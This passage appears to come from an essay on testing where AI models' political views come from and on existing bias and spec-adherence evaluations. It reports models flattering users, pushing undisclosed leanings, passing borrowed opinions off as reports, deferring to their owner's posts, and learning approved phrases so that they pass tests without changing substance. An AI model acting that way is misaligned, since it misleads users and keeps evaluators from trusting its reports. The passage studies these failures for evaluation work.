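Even if an editor corrected all four sentences, the reply would still mention only one opponent, the Catholic Church, and leave out every non-religious objection. Checking sentences one at a time can't catch this, because nothing is wrong with any of them, so the developer also needs to check the reply as a whole. It could ask informed supporters and opponents what important argument is missing, and if opponents kept naming the pressure on disabled patients, the reply would fail. The grading rules in *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, similarly treat omissions and uneven standards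 of proof as possible signs of political lean.

### Tests for borrowed views

A single answer doesn't reveal where a model's view came from, but a developer can change one part of the situation at a time and see whether the answer changes:

- **Change the question.** Ask "Should euthanasia be legal?" instead of "Do you think euthanasia should be legal?", much like the change from "who do you" to "who should one" that Willison tried on Grok.
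- **Change the owner.** Tell the model that a different company built it, and supply invented posts in which that company's owner opposes euthanasia.
- **Remove search.** Ask the same question with the search tools turned off.
- **Change the user.** Have the user favour legalisation in one version and oppose it in another.
- **Check the attributions.** Find out whether the people the model names really hold the views it gives them.

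The table shows what the first four changes should do to the answer, depending on where the model gets its view.

| Where the view comes from | Change the question | Change the owner | Remove search | Change the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model looks up its owner's opinion. | It may stop searching for the owner, and the answer may change. | The answer follows the new owner. | The model declines, or relies on what it remembers about the owner. | No change |
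| The model looks up its own past statements. | It may stop searching for them, and the answer may change. | No change | The model declines, or its answers vary. | No change |
| The model repeats the sources it finds. | No change | No change | The answer changes or disappears. | Little change |
| The model agrees with the user. | No change | No change | No change | The answer follows the user. |
| The model learned the view in training. | No change | No change | No change | No change |

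Attributions need a separate check because a model can present a borrowed view as a report. Suppose a model reads only its owner's posts and then writes, "Many experts think euthanasia should be legal." That is true, but the model has no good evidence for it, so the sentence fails the standard for reports. If the developer asks which experts, the model will name either nobody or people whose views it hasn't checked.

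All these tests need many wordings, because a developer that tested one English sentence would learn very little. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 political topics in 16 languages. They measured where each neutral text fell between the same model's arguments for the two sides. Differences among texts by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, made up 88% of the variation. This share stayed the same when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice, so the variation came from the phrasing of the requests. Of the other 12%, language explained about five times as much as the choice of model.

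The developer also has to allow for chance. If a model answers "Yes" to 90 of 100 wordings before a change of owner and to 84 after it, the difference could easily be luck, though a fall to 40 would be hard to explain that way.

Varying the user's opinion can distinguish flattery from the model's own leaning. Pradhan and colleagues first made each model choose a side, then scored its advice from −4 to +4, with positive scores for advice that favoured that side. Each question gives two scores: *a* when the user leans towards the model's side, and *b* when the user leans away from it.

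- Influence of the model's own side: (*a* + *b*) / 2
- Influence of the user's side: (*a* − *b*) / 2

A model that only flatters scores +4 and −4, so its own side has an influence of 0 and the user's side has an influence of 4. A model that presses its own view equally hard on everybody scores +4 both times, so its own side has an influence of 4 and the user's side has an influence of 0. A model that scores +3 and +1 pushes both users the same way, but pushes less hard on the one who disagrees. Its own side has an influence of 2 and the user's side has an influence of 1.

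In one kind of request, users described a question someone had asked them and said which way they leaned. The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with the model's own and in 16% when it agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed one in 42% of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in only 1%. Pradhan and colleagues used other language models to label the replies and haven't checked those labels against human judgements. They also used only one English template for each kind of request.

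Another way to detect flattery is to compare a model's reply to a user with its judgement when it isn't addressing that user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) made this comparison with seven models and two collections of online posts. The replies to users shifted towards agreement or taking no stance.

If none of the changes affects the answer, the developer knows that the view is stable but not where it came from. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from observing a model, from process evidence, which comes from understanding what its developer did. Only process evidence could show whether the developer deliberately trained the view into the model.

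### What existing evaluations measure

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) contains the closest existing measure to the four-way sorting. Liu and Ren gave eight models 104 questions and claims, asking in one version what experts generally hold and in another what the model's own position is. Two judge models then labelled each sentence as a fact or report, as the speaker's own stance, or as filler. With filler excluded, all eight models used a higher share of stance sentences when asked for their own position. The increase ranged from 9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55 for Gemma 3 27B. So models already switch between reporting and endorsing to some extent when a user makes clear which she wants. To use this scheme for the four-way sorting, a developer would have to separate facts from reports and add a class for conditionals.

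OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, each worded in five ways that range from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A grader model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own, which OpenAI calls "personal political expression";
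- covering only one side of a question that has several legitimate ones;
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The three most common faults were personal political expression, one-sided coverage, and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics.

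A separate score for personal expression is useful, but it would count "I lean towards legalisation" as a fault even if the model disclosed the opinion's source. A model could also improve its score by attributing the same opinion to unnamed experts. OpenAI's test also excluded web search, so it wouldn't detect a model that looked up its owner's posts.

For its test of matching requests from opposite political sides, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, asking for things such as a persuasive essay or a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally well:

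| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and the other models ran with theirs. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Using a Claude model as the grader seems to matter less, since its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of the samples they both graded. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time.

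Amayuelas and colleagues applied the same procedure to 12,318 pairs in their 16 languages and found 14.5% uneven. The unevenness was greatest on gender, immigration and climate change, and ran in the same direction in all 11 models. The share of pairs rated even-handed depended on the grader, ranging from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judge models from different developers.

The six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could all argue either side, but they leaned towards their own side to different degrees when users asked for help with a decision. A model can therefore score well on paired requests and still give advice with undisclosed leanings.

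Other evaluations test whether models follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers. It used 20 prompts for each of 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 2,360 in all. In the main comparison, a model from each of these three companies judged whether that company's models followed its rules. Anthropic's models did so 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

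The audit also shows how a badly worded rule can mislead a judge. OpenAI had told its models to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges therefore failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR might have saved someone's life. Similarly, if a rule required models to attribute every opinion, a judge might pass "Some people say slavery is wrong" and fail "Slavery is wrong".

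*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own later test, which has 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the *Model Spec*. Each prompt comes with a short note explaining what compliance would mean, which made the grading more accurate. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, so these totals are weak evidence of how well a model follows any particular rule, such as one about endorsements.

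### Sentences that mix facts and values

Some sentences that sound factual also contain a value judgment. For example, whether "the safeguards work" is true depends on how many mistakes a person is willing to accept.

A model can often split such a sentence. It can state as a fact how many patients died under pressure from relatives, and then say, "If you think even one such death is too many, these safeguards aren't good enough." Where it can't, raters could treat the whole sentence as an endorsement. Liu and Ren discard a sentence if their two judges label it differently. A developer could instead keep disputed sentences and hold them to the standard for endorsements. The model would then sometimes disclose a leaning unnecessarily, but it couldn't as easily pass off a value judgement as a fact.

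Choosing which facts to mention also reflects values, so sorting sentences into reports and endorsements can't make an answer perfectly neutral. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how senior experts wrote standards for grading neutrality, including a separate one for "should" questions. Even an answer that meets every standard is rated only as "approximate neutrality".

### Would people want to read such answers?

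The rule doesn't require an answer to print "fact" or "report" after every sentence, which would be tiresome. Readers can already tell what kind of sentence they are reading from phrases such as "The Church teaches", "If you think" and "I lean". Only raters need the labels. Even without labels, the sample reply takes eight sentences to answer a yes-or-no question.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. They compared the models' usual answers with one-sided answers and with balanced ones, which gave each side a short paragraph. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

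| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the reader's own side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Readers' approval fell only slightly on average when an answer included the other side's case. It fell much more on some issues, such as abortion, where conservative approval dropped by 26 percentage points. Participants rarely disliked balanced answers, but when they did, they complained more often about clarity and about presenting two sides where they saw only one. The study didn't test an answer that gave both sides and then disclosed a leaning, so it doesn't show how readers would react to the last two sentences of the sample reply.

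A user who wants a short answer can still get an honest one, such as "I lean towards yes, because of how my developer trained me." She can then ask for the arguments.

### Learning the labels without the substance

A model can learn the approved phrases without changing anything else. Liu and Ren found that when they asked only "What is your take?", most models used almost no phrases such as "I think", but sentences that took a stance still made up 27% to 48% of what they wrote, excluding filler. Training a model to avoid "I think" would therefore remove very few of its endorsements.

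Disclosures can become equally empty if a developer trains a model to end every political answer with "This view comes from my training", whether or not it has a view. To check for this, the developer could compare the model's disclosures with its test results. The model should disclose a leaning on questions where it reliably takes one side, but not where its answer changes with the wording. Muse has strong positions on most public policy questions and Sonnet on hardly any, so users would learn nothing if both models attached the same disclosure to every policy answer.

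The developer should also keep some of the tests out of training, including some invented owners and wordings. Otherwise the model may learn to give steady answers only in situations it was trained on.

Researchers who can inspect a model's internal activity can also compare its disclosures with what a probe detects. Pradhan and colleagues' probe detected a leaning before the model wrote its first word, even when the model was arguing a side on request. Counteracting the leaning had reversed the advice of two models, but it hardly changed the arguments that users had requested. The researchers conclude that training a model to disclose its position is feasible. They also warn that the probe may partly track something other than agreement, so a developer shouldn't rely on it without the behavioural tests.
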